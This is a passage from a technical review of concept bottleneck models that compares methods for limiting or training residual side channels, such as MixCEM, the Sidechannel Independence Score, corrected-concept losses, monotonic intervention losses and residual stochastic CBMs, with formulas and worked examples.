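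MixCEM also met the standard of bounded intervenability in most of the tests. It fell short on CIFAR-10 and for a short stretch of the curve on the CelebA faces, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute to unreliable concept labels. It exceeded the standard on the incomplete animal task when all concepts were corrected. The nine concepts in that task can't separate all the species, so MixCEM must still have got some useful information from the noisy images.

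Without corrections, MixCEM's advantage is much smaller. On incomplete bird data with 5% noise, it scored 29.7% and the CEM 24.1%, compared with roughly 74% for both on clean photographs. The gate can remove a misleading residual, but the wrong concept predictions remain until someone corrects them.

Noise is a favourable test for the gate because it makes the concepts harder to recognise, whereas a changed background may not. In TravelingBirds, a version of the bird dataset, each species appears against a characteristic background during training, but the backgrounds no longer match the species in the test images. A model could still predict black wings with high confidence while its residual encodes the misleading background, and the gate would then let the residual through.

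MixCEM nevertheless did better than IntCEM on the incomplete version of this task, by more than ten points once all concepts were corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the global vectors explain the difference, because they are the same for every image and so can't encode its background. On the complete version, without corrections, a probabilistic CBM that also uses global vectors did better than MixCEM, which supports their explanation.

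Under some shifts, neither the gate nor human correction works. If an X-ray is so degraded that a specialist can't tell whether a bone spur is present, nobody can correct that concept, and MixCEM may still let part of the corrupted residual through. CREAM's channel could be switched off, but the decision would then depend on a concept that neither the model nor the specialist can identify from the image.

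## Penalising the difference the residual makes to predictions

Channel dropout trains a model to work without its residual, but turning the residual on may still change the model's predictions. Debot and Marra measure how often this happens and penalise it during training. They express very different designs as one model so that they can compare them.

### One formula for many designs

The common model is

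p(y | x) = Σ_c Σ_z p(c | x) p(z | x) p(y | c, z),

where z is the residual. The network predicts the concepts c and the residual z separately from the input x, and the label predictor p(y | c, z) combines them. The sums average over every value that c and z could take, weighted by probability. An ordinary hybrid CBM computes a single c and a single z for each input, so the sums disappear and the formula reduces to ŷ = f(c, z).

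The designs differ in what z is. In a hybrid CBM it is a free vector, and in a concept embedding model (CEM) it is a pair of vectors for each concept. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), in which z is the choice of one logic rule from a learned list. In the related Deep Concept Reasoner, z is a new rule that a network generates for each input.

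Concept-only mode replaces p(z | x) with p(z), which is the same for every input:

p₀(y | x) = Σ_c Σ_z p(c | x) p(z) p(y | c, z).

The concepts still depend on the image, but the residual no longer does. For vector residuals, Debot and Marra use the average residual, because the natural choice for p(z), the distribution of residuals over the training data, would require running the label predictor once per training example. When they train with their penalty, the model learns a constant residual for the concept-only mode. In the CEM, these constants serve the same purpose as MixCEM's global vectors. In CMR, the concept-only mode applies every rule on the list and outputs yes if any rule does.

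### The Sidechannel Independence Score

The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the full model and its concept-only mode give the same answer. If they agree on 870 of 1,000 test images, the score is 0.87. Computing it requires no true labels. A user can also make the same comparison for a single input to see whether the residual changed that decision.

A score from a finite test set is only an estimate. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded values is likely to stray from its expected value, and put the margin for 1,000 test cases at 2 points with 95% confidence. The inequality actually gives

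√(ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.043,

or about 4.3 points either way. A margin of 2 points takes about 4,600 cases.

The score also limits accuracy. The full model can be right only where concept-only mode is right or where the two disagree, so

full accuracy ≤ concept-only accuracy + (1 − SIS).

On the incomplete FashionMNIST task, CREAM classified about 57% of the images correctly without its residual and 92% with it, so its score can't be above 0.65. When concepts are missing, a model can't have both a high score and high accuracy, however well it is trained.

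A count of agreements doesn't change when the weights change slightly, so gradient descent can't optimise it directly. The training penalty uses the divergence between the two modes' label probabilities instead:

usual losses + w × divergence between p(y | x) and p₀(y | x).

With w = 0 this is ordinary training. With a very large w, the residual can hardly affect the output, and the model behaves like a plain CBM.

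### Faces and sums of digits

Debot and Marra tested the penalty on two datasets. In CelebA, the model predicts whether a face is male, young and attractive from other facial attributes, which are not sufficient for the task. In MNIST-Addition, the model predicts the sum of two handwritten digits. The concepts are the identities of the digits, which fully determine the sum.

They tested five designs. The hybrid CBM appears twice, once with a neural network as its label predictor and once with a single linear layer.

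| Design | Label predictor | Can a person read it? | What it can compute in concept-only mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid CBM, neural | Neural network | No | Any function |
| CEM | Neural network | No | Any function |
| Hybrid CBM, linear | Linear layer | Yes | Linear functions |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | Logic rule | Yes | Linear functions |
| CMR | Logic rules | Yes | Depends on the number of rules |

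All the models received yes-or-no concepts, which Debot and Marra obtained by thresholding the predicted probabilities at 50%. This keeps extra information out of the concept units. The label predictor learned from predicted concepts rather than true ones, so nothing in the ordinary training discouraged the residual from copying the concepts.

Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even the two neural designs on MNIST-Addition, which could have computed every sum from the digits. Debot and Marra call the residual completely unnecessary there, which is right when the model uses the true concepts. Predicted concepts contain mistakes, however, and a residual can record that a digit predicted to be a 4 might be a 9. With the penalty, the neural designs reached high accuracy on the sums without relying on the residual.

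A higher score is weak evidence on its own, because the penalty trains models to score higher. The comparison is also uneven, because in concept-only mode penalised models use a constant learned for that purpose, whereas the others use an average residual that their label predictor may never have received in training. A non-linear predictor could respond erratically to such an average, which would lower the unpenalised models' scores somewhat.

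The correction curves are more convincing because they don't involve concept-only mode. Debot and Marra took the most accurate version of each design, retrained it with different values of w and corrected the concepts in random order. The penalised models gained more from corrections.

On CelebA, the penalty also moved most of the linear hybrid's total weight from the residual to the concepts. The large weights for "young" were now on concepts such as "gray hair" instead of residual neurons. The most accurate version without the penalty scored 84.94%, and the most accurate one with it scored 84.75%. This small drop suggests that much of the residual's influence had duplicated information in the concepts, since accuracy should have fallen further if the residual had been supplying information that the concepts lacked.

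Two existing methods raised the score less. Dropout, which switches the residual off at random, helped only as long as accuracy didn't suffer. This is to be expected, because dropout trains the model to be accurate both with and without the residual, but not to give the same answer in both cases. Where the concepts are insufficient, the best full model and the best concept-only model give different answers. The other method, much like PCBM-h, trains the concept part to predict the label by itself and then adds the residual's output. It improved the score only slightly.

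### Responding to corrections and relying on the residual

Debot and Marra argue that a model can have good correction curves and still rely on its residual. The bird model that Zabounidis and colleagues trained without a penalty supports this, since it became more accurate when given the true concepts but lost little accuracy when given another bird's concepts.

Such reliance is not clearly a fault. On CIFAR-100, the model with the mutual-information penalty responded best to corrections, but its SIS could be at most about 0.6, because superclasses alone allow only 20% accuracy and the model scored 60% unaided. The residual was distinguishing between the five classes in a superclass, as intended. This model would suit a user who wants corrections to work, but not one who wants to know why it predicted "lion" rather than "tiger".

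Debot and Marra also claim that the implication holds in the other direction, so that minimising reliance on the residual entails using the concepts. This is false, at least for the score, because a model that always gives the same answer has a perfect SIS but uses neither the concepts nor the residual. The earlier made-up example, in which the label equals one concept and the residual holds four copies of it, is a less trivial counterexample. Each of the five inputs has a weight of 0.2, and the model answers yes when the weighted total is above 0.5.

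Suppose the concept is present in half of the images, so that the average copy is 0.5. In concept-only mode the four copies always contribute 0.4, and the totals are:

| Predicted concept | Full model | Concept-only mode | Answer in both modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1.0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Absent | 0.0 | 0.4 | No |

The two modes always agree, so the SIS is 1. But correcting a missed concept raises the total only to 0.2, so the answer remains no. The score compares the two modes on uncorrected inputs, where the named concept and its copies match, whereas a correction makes them differ.

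The training penalty is stricter than the score. If the totals are read as probabilities, the penalty treats 1.0 and 0.6 as different predictions, even though both mean yes. The divergence is zero only when the copies have no weight, and then a correction has its full effect. This probably explains why the penalty steepened the correction curves. It also means a high SIS is less trustworthy when the model was trained another way.

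Corrections can also do harm in a model with a high score. In the earlier tumour example, the residual recorded whether a tumour was unusual for its grade. Fixing the residual at "usual" would change the answer for only about 10% of patients, which gives a score near 0.9. But correcting the grade without changing the residual could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Verghese and colleagues call this intervention harm and define it as a rise in the expected task loss after a correction. This rise can't be calculated from the agreement between two uncorrected predictions.

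The score also doesn't measure the quality of the concepts. A plain CBM has no residual and therefore scores 1, even if its "concepts" are random directions that preserve all the features. When one answer is common, the score needs a baseline, because two unrelated predictors that each answer yes 90% of the time agree on 82% of inputs by chance. For MNIST-Addition, where each of the 19 possible sums is a separate yes-or-no output and nearly all the right answers are no, Debot and Marra used stricter versions of accuracy and SIS that treat the outputs as a set.

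### Readable functions and unreadable inputs

Debot and Marra distinguish two things that people often mean by an interpretable decision. One is a readable representation, where the values behind the decision have a human meaning. The other is a readable function, where a person can follow the step from those values to the label. A linear layer is a readable function, but reading it explains very little if its largest weight is on an unnamed neuron.

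Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025) drew an earlier form of this distinction in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, where they called the two properties semantic and functional transparency. They consider a system interpretable to a user who can interact with it and accurately predict its outputs. Checking this directly is impractical for large systems, because 30 yes-or-no variables already have about a billion combinations. They therefore suggest letting a network pick a simple function for each input. They compare this to a thermostat with 365 knobs, only one of which works on any given day, and a light that marks the working knob, so the user has to understand only one knob at a time. In models such as CMR, a neural network controls the light.

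Debot and colleagues proved how much such a network can do. Three rules are enough for CMR to give any answer to any input, whatever the concepts are:

- Answer yes.
- Answer yes if every concept is present.
- Answer yes if every concept is absent.

The network outputs yes by selecting the unconditional rule. It outputs no by selecting "every concept is present" if at least one concept is missing, and "every concept is absent" otherwise. Anyone can read these rules, but the network determines the answer by selecting among them. If it selects the unconditional rule, no correction changes the answer. If it selects "every concept is present", a correction changes the answer only if it supplies the last missing concept.

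The 2024 paper acknowledged that the selector would then be a proxy for the label, and added a training term that makes rules resemble the concepts of the inputs they apply to. Debot and Marra turned this term off in their 2025 experiments, so those results don't show how well it protects CMR. Because the rules are readable, a user can also check them before deployment for a property such as "never answer 'apple' when the object is blue". A rule that always outputs yes would fail this check.

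*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rules with a few formulas, called experts, and again uses a network to select one. When concepts were missing from the bird and animal datasets, using several experts recovered accuracy. The formulas use only the concepts, so the missing information must have come through the selector, which the paper describes as a black box. The paper's measure of complexity counts the symbols in the formulas but excludes the selector.

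In an extreme case on CIFAR-100, five experts could each name one class per superclass, with one turning "large carnivore" into "bear" and another turning it into "lion". Every formula would be a simple lookup, and correcting the superclass would work. But the selector alone would choose between bear and lion, and the formulas would not explain that choice.

### When a readable predictor needs the residual

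A simple label predictor can create a need for the residual. Debot and Marra's example is a label that equals the XOR of two concepts, c₁ and c₂. A linear layer given only the concepts can get at most three of the four combinations right. If the residual holds two features, "c₁ without c₂" and "c₂ without c₁", the layer only has to add them. The concepts are complete and the function is readable, but the weights on the named concepts can all be zero. A neural label predictor could compute XOR from the concepts without the residual.

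MNIST-Addition contains the same problem. When both digits are 0 or 1, their sum is 1 only if exactly one of them is a 1, which is XOR. The designs limited to linear functions could therefore be either accurate or independent of their residual on this task, but not both.

This supports the argument that a readable predictor may increase reliance, though the result depends partly on the form of the output. Debot and Marra's linear model makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each sum. Suppose it picked the sum with the highest score instead. For digits i and j, it could give each candidate sum s the score

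2s(i + j) − s²,

which is linear in the digits and highest when s = i + j. A linear layer could then solve the task from the concepts alone.

Other readable functions also avoid the problem. XOR is c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂, so a single multiplication is enough. De Santis and colleagues let their classification formulas use addition, subtraction and multiplication. For images of a pendulum, they also allowed functions such as sine. Their method recovered the true formula for the pendulum's horizontal position, and correcting the concepts cut the error almost to zero. *LogicCBMs* (2025) adds trainable logic gates between the concepts and the classes for a similar reason.

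A model that can express a suitable function doesn't always learn it. CMR's concept-only mode can express "the sum is 9" with ten rules, one for each pair of digits that adds up to 9, but ordinary training didn't produce such rules. When Debot and Marra supplied rules from a decision tree fitted to the true concepts, CMR's accuracy and score were both near-perfect.

### Why independence is a different goal

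Debot and Marra argue that making the residual independent of the concepts, as penalties on shared information are meant to do, doesn't ensure that decisions are based on the concepts. An independent residual can still contain other information about the label, as it does on CIFAR-100, and can determine the decision.

Independence isn't necessary either, because the residual's contents don't matter if the label predictor ignores them. Debot and Marra also describe a CMR with complete concepts, whose selector chooses a suitable rule for each image. If the selected rule gives the same answer as all the rules together, the decision follows from the concepts, even though the choice of rule also depends on them. Making that choice independent of the concepts would make it independent of the label too, because complete concepts determine the label. The selector could then do no better than choose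 at random, and accuracy would fall sharply.

The argument works for CMR, but it doesn't favour the SIS penalty in every case. In the XOR example, an independence penalty would remove the two features that the linear layer needs, and accuracy would fall to 75%. A strong SIS penalty would have the same result, since a linear model can't compute XOR from the concepts alone and so can't exceed 75% in concept-only mode.

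Replacing the constant with a prediction of the residual from the concepts would also make concept-only mode more capable. Havasi and colleagues had trained a network to make such predictions for their completeness score. With it, even the linear model could solve XOR, because the network could compute the nonlinear part. Debot and Marra rejected this option because it would put an uninterpretable network between the concepts and the decision, and a model could score highly even though nobody could follow how its concepts led to the answer.

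## Training on corrected concepts, and the dispute over harmless leakage

Debot and Marra's proposed penalty reduces the residual's influence. Espinosa Zarlenga instead leaves the residual at full strength and trains the label predictor on the inputs it will receive once a person has corrected every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the results show researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it.

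### The corrected-concept loss

For a hybrid CBM, the additional loss is

L_int = E[task loss of f(c, r(x))],

where c holds the true concepts from the dataset and r(x) is the residual that the network computes from the image. Training minimises

task loss + λ_c × concept loss + λ_int × L_int.

The ordinary task loss still trains f on predicted concepts, while L_int trains the same f on true ones. As in the model of Havasi and colleagues, this encourages f to rely on the named units rather than on copies of the concepts in the residual, which repeat the model's mistakes. The extra loss needs only one more run of the label predictor per example and lengthened a CEM's training by about 10%.

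A plain CBM has no residual, so L_int is the loss of f on the true concepts. When λ_int is very large, only this loss affects f, and the limiting case is independent training. MixCEM computes a similar loss from its global vectors but removes the residual, whereas L_int keeps it so that the model can learn what to add to concepts that are already correct.

Another technique, which takes less computation, is to make random corrections during training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced it with the CEM in 2022, and it usually replaces each predicted concept with its true value a quarter of the time. CEMs trained this way responded much better to corrections than CEMs trained without it. On the CelebA faces, they overtook plain CBMs once most of the concepts were correct. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) added a loss on sampled sequences of corrections. The resulting model, IntCEM,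 did better than an ordinary CEM within five corrections at every setting tested, though a large weight on the new loss could reduce accuracy before any correction.

Espinosa Zarlenga describes random corrections as an approximation of L_int, but the two train the model on very different inputs. L_int prepares it only for full correction, while random corrections mostly prepare it for partial correction. If each of 22 concepts has an independent one-in-four chance of being replaced, five or six are replaced on average, and all 22 are replaced together about once in 18 trillion draws.

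### A definition of benign leakage

Suppose that the representation of each concept has a part C̄_i that a correction overwrites and a residual part R_i that it leaves alone. In a hybrid CBM, C̄_i is the named unit and all the concepts share one residual. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first is sufficiency:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

The right side is the information missing from the concepts, which is 2.3 bits in the CIFAR-100 example. Sufficiency means that the residual supplies all of it.

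The other condition is localisation:

I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C₋ᵢ).

Here C₋ᵢ stands for all the true concepts except concept i, and Ĉ₋ᵢ for the model's representations of them. The right side is the information that true concept i adds about the label once the other true concepts are known. The left side is the information that the overwritable part adds once everything else that reaches the label predictor is known. If the residual contains an exact copy of the unit, the unit adds no information, so copying violates the condition whenever the true concept does add some.

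But when concepts are redundant, localisation is a weak requirement. In the complete bird data, 111 of the 112 true attributes are probably enough to identify almost every species. The right side is then close to zero, and a residual that copied every concept would meet the requirement.

Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as I(y; ĉ | c), the information that a model's concept representation adds about the label beyond the true concepts. If the representation includes the residual, sufficiency requires essentially this quantity to be large. The two sides can therefore disagree on whether a model should have any leakage even when they agree on how much it has.

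### What the proof covers

Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising L_int is equivalent to achieving sufficiency, under two assumptions. A correction must leave the residual untouched, and the label predictor must be flexible enough to make the best possible use of its inputs. For a given residual, the lowest possible cross-entropy loss is then the uncertainty that remains about the label,

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

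Because H(Y | C) depends only on the data, the residual that lowers the loss most is the one with the most information about Y that the concepts lack.

The proof doesn't extend to localisation. A residual that encodes the species directly also contains all the missing information, so the label predictor could minimise L_int without using any concept. Such a model would satisfy the theorem, but correcting its concepts wouldn't change its predictions.

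To explain why this doesn't usually happen, Espinosa Zarlenga appeals to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simpler solutions among those that fit the data equally well. A model that uses the true concepts has to encode only the missing information in its residual, while a model that ignores them also has to store the concepts there a second time. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the first model is simpler, so a heavy weight on L_int should lead to it. This explanation is a hypothesis, with no proof and no measure of simplicity.

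The most striking evidence for it comes from a network trained without a concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 neurons in the next-to-last layer of an ordinary bird classifier and replaced their values with those of the 22 true concepts in the incomplete bird dataset when computing L_int. After training, correcting those neurons improved the network's decisions. The neurons had also come to predict their assigned concepts, with an average AUC of 80.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

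The two training losses provide a more direct explanation than simplicity. L_int trains the label predictor to treat a high value in the "black wings" neuron as evidence for species with black wings. The ordinary task loss then trains the network's own output through the same weights, so a high value in that neuron for those species lowers the loss. The network also did receive the concept labels, but as inputs to the label predictor instead of targets for the neurons.

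The datasets also make this outcome more likely. On the incomplete bird data, the true attributes predict the species more accurately than an ordinary network does. The same is true on CIFAR-10, where Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) reported 80.8% for an ordinary network and 89.3% for a plain CBM with every concept corrected. In both cases, using the true concepts improves the label predictor's accuracy, whether or not doing so is simpler. A fairer test of the hypothesis would use concepts that the network can recognise perfectly.

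A residual can also get around the loss by memorising the training images. Espinosa Zarlenga expected this on SUN, a dataset of scenes with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class, and trained some of the SUN models with 75% dropout on the residual units. Laguna and colleagues had already found that training on true concepts had little effect when the other inputs came from a network trained to predict the label.

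### A hybrid with 500 free dimensions

The main experiment was an attempt to repair the hybrid CBM that corrections had not helped on the incomplete bird dataset. That model has 22 named concepts, 500 free dimensions and a linear label predictor. With λ_int set to 5, corrections helped it a great deal.

Espinosa Zarlenga compared the repaired hybrid with an independently trained CBM, a nearly leak-free baseline. Before any correction, the hybrid classified 73.3% of the photographs correctly and the baseline 47.6%. Their concept predictions were about equally good, with average AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the baseline was after all 22 concepts had been corrected, so the hybrid's residual was still contributing useful information.

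The label predictors of the repaired hybrid and the baseline also gave their largest weights to mostly the same inputs. Of the top five inputs for each species, the two models shared 4.31 on average, compared with 4.45 for two baselines and 2.01 for a hybrid trained without L_int. The pattern held for other numbers of top inputs.

This shows that L_int moved weight back to the named concepts, but the residual may still matter. The other 500 weights can each be small and still have a large combined effect, especially since the free units have no fixed scale. The accuracies suggest that the combined effect is large. If the hybrid's concept-only mode is no better than the baseline, the residual must change the answer for at least a quarter of the photographs.

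L_int also made corrections more effective in five other designs, including post-hoc CBMs with and without a residual. Espinosa Zarlenga found similar results for hybrids and CEMs on four more tasks, including CIFAR-10 and the animal dataset with nine concepts. On the animal dataset, L_int also raised the accuracy of a jointly trained CBM without a residual above that of the independent CBM, but the first few corrections then lowered it. The model had stored the missing information in its concept units, where corrections erased it. The loss therefore works best when the model can store leaked information outside its concept units.

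### The case against leakage

Parisini and colleagues consider a model interpretable if a person can trace its output to the levels of its named concepts. Leakage breaks that link, and concept accuracy doesn't reveal the break. The researchers trained two CBMs on computer-generated pictures of simple objects, giving the concept loss ten times as much weight in the first as in the second. Both models predicted every concept and every label correctly. Replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones left the first model's label accuracy unchanged, but lowered the second's to about 33% because it removed the small differences in value on which that model's decisions depended.

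To measure this, they compare how much a predicted concept ĉ_i and the true concept c_i each reveal about the label:

leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

Across eight sets of CBMs, the average of this score correlated with the accuracy lost to corrections (coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84). Removing concepts from the training data increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. When the concepts are insufficient for a task and no more are available, Parisini and colleagues recommend concluding that the dataset doesn't suit a concept-based model. They acknowledge residual channels as a possible remedy, but warn that a model may rely on them so heavily that it becomes an ordinary network.

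Random corrections during training can add a form of leakage. In a CEM, a random correction always selects whichever of a concept's two vectors matches the concept's true value. The model can therefore lower its loss by putting more information about the label in the vector it predicts to be the true one. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and found it on two of five datasets, including the bird dataset. A correction may then help partly because it selects a more informative vector, regardless of what the concept means. A hybrid trained with L_int can't leak in this way, because its residual is the same whichever value a person enters.

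Almudévar and colleagues also object that an ordinary CBM offers no principled way to choose the value entered in a correction, because the concept alone doesn't determine the unit's value. L_int addresses this in practice by training the label predictor on the exact values that a correction will insert, but it doesn't stop the unit from encoding other information before the correction.

### How well the replies hold up

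Espinosa Zarlenga replies that leakage doesn't necessarily prevent useful corrections, and the repaired hybrid is a clear example. Parisini and colleagues had also found that some of their CEMs leaked heavily and still responded well to corrections. They concluded that responding well to corrections doesn't prove a model is interpretable, while Espinosa Zarlenga treats it as one of the main measurable signs of interpretability.

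The reply on interpretability is weaker. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the field has no agreed, measurable definition of interpretability, so the claim that leakage reduces it can't be tested. By the usual measures, such as concept accuracy, corrections and weights, the repaired hybrid looks as good as the baseline or better. But the two CBMs with perfect concepts show that concept accuracy reveals little about leakage. Makonnen and colleagues also object that leakage prevents users from reading a unit's value as the probability of its concept. A high AUC doesn't show otherwise, because AUC measures only how well a unit ranks images.

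Debot and Marra's SIS does separate the models. It is 1 for the baseline, which has no residual, and at most about 0.74 for the repaired hybrid, under the same assumption as before about its concept-only mode. This fits their point that a model can respond well to corrections and still rely on its residual.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when the concepts are incomplete, no model can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. This confuses the prediction with the true label. A leak-free model with incomplete concepts will often be wrong, but its concepts still determine its answer, so a person can see how it made the mistake. In the hybrid, part of the reason for the answer is hidden even when the answer is right.

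The practical argument is stronger. The baseline misclassifies more than half of the photographs, and few people would accept that error rate just to make mistakes easier to trace. Most real concept sets are incomplete, so the advice of Parisini and colleagues would rule out concept-based models for many tasks. A model with leakage can still offer a partial explanation and corrections that work, which is more than an ordinary network offers.

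The hybrid also removes one of the dangers in their cancer example, where a model encodes signs of the cancer's spread in its value for tumour grade. If those signs are in a separate residual, correcting the grade no longer erases them. But a doctor still can't see or correct what the model has inferred about the spread. If the residual has learned a misleading pattern, such as a mark that one hospital leaves on its slides, L_int may reinforce it, because the pattern also predicts the label in the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts and leakage poisoning on unfamiliar inputs are legitimate concerns, but considers them general problems of neural networks.

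### Correcting only some of the concepts

In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues published a paper with researchers from both sides of the dispute, including Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, a co-author of the Parisini paper. They measured intervention harm, the rise in average task loss after a correction, with the residual held fixed.

Their theorem on arbitrarily harmful corrections is a problem for the definition of benign leakage, but less of a problem for L_int. The example in the proof has only one named concept, so correcting it is a full correction, and L_int directly penalises prediction errors after a full correction. The residual in the example records whether the predicted concept differs from a missing factor. Training with L_int would favour a residual that records the missing factor itself, which would remove the harm.

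Partial correction is a more serious problem because people rarely check every concept. With 50 concepts, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations of corrected and uncorrected concepts. The ordinary task loss covers the case with no corrections and L_int covers the case with all 50, but neither covers the cases in between.

A made-up example shows how correcting only some concepts can do harm. Suppose that a black crown adds 1 to the score for a species and black wings subtract 1. In an overexposed photograph of a bird with both, the model misses both, so they contribute 0, which is also the correct total (1 − 1 = 0). If a person corrects only the crown, the total becomes 1 and the model may choose the wrong species. Correcting the wings as well brings it back to 0. Both training losses are low for this model, because the two mistakes cancel before any correction and are gone after a full one.

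Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

L_mono = E[max(0, loss after correcting S and i − loss after correcting S)].

During training, they draw a random set S of corrected concepts and one further concept i, and compare the task loss before and after correcting i. They sample five such steps for each batch of images. The gradient of this loss adjusts the residual and the label predictor but doesn't pass through the concept predictions, so training can't reduce the penalty by distorting those predictions.

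They first tested the losses on artificial data with five named concepts and between two and fifteen hidden ones. They checked all 120 orders in which the named concepts could be corrected. Without either loss, 84% of the orders included a harmful partial correction. L_int made full correction beneficial on average but left some partial corrections harmful. Adding L_mono reduced the largest harm from a partial correction by up to 99.7%. L_mono alone was less effective than L_int at preventing harm from full correction. That harm increased as the label depended more on the hidden concepts.

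For the bird photographs, they drew 80 different sets of 50 attributes and trained three hybrids on each, with 32 free dimensions and features from CLIP. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without L_int or L_mono, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198. With L_int, the same corrections lowered it by 0.0019. The table shows the effect of adding L_mono.

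| | L_int only | L_int and L_mono |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in loss after a partial correction | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders with a harmful partial correction | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Accuracy before correction | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Mean squared error of the concepts | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

The hybrids without either loss had an accuracy of 77.94% and a concept error of 0.1410. Adding the losses hardly changed accuracy, but L_int raised the concept error by about 10%, and L_mono undid only part of that increase. The error probably rose because L_int increases the weights on the named units, which gives the task loss more influence on what those units encode.

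The percentages of harmful orders exaggerate the harm, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss at any intermediate point is more than 0.00000001 above its starting value. The largest average rise under L_int was 0.0054, which means that the probability given to the right species fell by only about half a percent of its value. These are averages over the test set, so the probability may have fallen much more for individual photographs.

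The benefits are just as small. A fall of 0.0019 after correcting all 50 concepts means the probability of the right species rose by about 0.2% of its value. These models' decisions hardly depend on the concepts, unlike those of the hybrid with 500 free dimensions. This is probably in part because Verghese and colleagues used the original labels for each photograph, including the crowdworkers' mistakes, while the earlier experiment used cleaned labels for each species. The weight on L_int was also smaller, at 1 instead of 5.

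Low harm can therefore be a sign that a model ignores its concepts. If corrections changed nothing, L_mono would be zero and no order of corrections would be harmful. A useful test has to measure how much corrections help as well as how often they hurt, preferably on a task where the true concepts clearly improve the decision.

The random orders probably exaggerate the problem in one respect, because correcting attributes one at a time, instead of in related groups, can produce impossible birds, with wings marked as both red and black. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harm may come from such combinations, and suggest training on more realistic ones. Their experiments also lack a comparison with training on random corrections, which already exposes a model to partly corrected concepts and is simpler to add.

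They trace much of the harm to the mismatch between a corrected concept and a residual computed before the correction. L_mono trains the label predictor to handle that mismatch. Marcou and colleagues try to remove it by updating the residual as well. Their model treats concepts and residual as jointly Gaussian, and it also uses the corrected-concept loss.

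## A residual that updates when a concept is corrected

In a hybrid CBM, the residual can still reflect a mistake after a person has corrected the concept. In October 2026, Marcou and colleagues introduced a model that revises the residual whenever someone corrects a concept.

The model, called a residual stochastic CBM (Res-SCBM), builds on *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), which introduced a way to link the named concepts to one another.

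### Links among the named concepts

In an ordinary CBM, correcting the colour of a bird's breast does not change the predicted colour of its underparts, though the two often match. A stochastic CBM (SCBM) instead predicts a multivariate Gaussian over all the concept logits, with a mean for each logit and a covariance for each pair. The covariance describes how errors on the two concepts tend to go together. If it is positive and a person raises one logit, the model raises the other too. The autoregressive predictor of Havasi and colleagues has a similar effect but must predict the concepts one after another.

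In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) measured what these links contribute without a residual. They froze a finished CBM for the complete bird dataset and trained only a small added part that supplies the covariances. Training this part took about 12 minutes, compared with two hours for the CBM. They summarised each correction curve by the area under it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

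When they corrected the least certain concepts first, the links raised the area from 0.955 to 0.968, or to 0.970 if training included random corrections. When they corrected concepts in random order, the links raised it from 0.893 to 0.908, but the version trained with random corrections scored only 0.885. Links among named concepts can therefore make corrections more effective by themselves, so a better curve for a Res-SCBM doesn't necessarily come from its residual.

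### Adding the residual to the Gaussian

A Res-SCBM puts the residual logits into the same Gaussian as the concept logits. The covariance matrix then has four blocks:

| | Concept logits | Residual logits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concept logits** | Σ_cc | Σ_cr |
| **Residual logits** | Σ_rc | Σ_rr |

Σ_cc holds the covariances among concepts, as in an SCBM, and Σ_rr holds those within the residual. Σ_cr and its transpose, Σ_rc, hold the covariances between the concepts and the residual. The network computes the means and covariances separately for each image.

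To make a prediction, the model samples logits from the Gaussian, converts them to probabilities and uses each probability to sample a 0 or 1. A linear label predictor takes these binary values for both the concepts and the residual.

Suppose a person corrects every concept, which changes the concept logits from their predicted means μ_c to new values z′_c. The residual's mean then moves from μ_r to

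μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z′_c − μ_c).

This is the standard formula for updating one part of a Gaussian once another part is known. The term in brackets is the size of the correction, and Σ_rc determines how much it changes each residual dimension. If a person corrects only some concepts, the formula uses only those corrections and updates the remaining concepts along with the residual.

For example, a model might have one concept and one residual dimension, each with variance 1, and a covariance of 0.6 between them. It predicts a concept logit of −2 and a residual logit of −1. A person corrects the concept, which raises its logit by 5, to 3. The residual logit then rises by 0.6 × 5 = 3, from −1 to 2, and its probability goes from 0.27 to 0.88. The residual's variance falls from 1 to 0.64, because knowing the concept removes some of the uncertainty.

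Σ_cc⁻¹ prevents double counting when concepts are correlated. Suppose two concepts each have a covariance of 0.6 with the residual, and both rise by 5. If the concepts are uncorrelated, the residual rises by 6. If they have a covariance of 0.8 with each other, it rises by 3.3, because the second correction adds little information to the first.

Updating the residual this way could solve the copying problem. In the earlier made-up example with four copies of a concept, correcting the missed concept raised the score only to 0.2, below the threshold of 0.5. The copies have a total weight of 0.8, so if each moves by a fraction b of the correction, the score rises to 0.2 + 0.8b. The answer changes once b is above 0.375.

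### The number that stands for "present"

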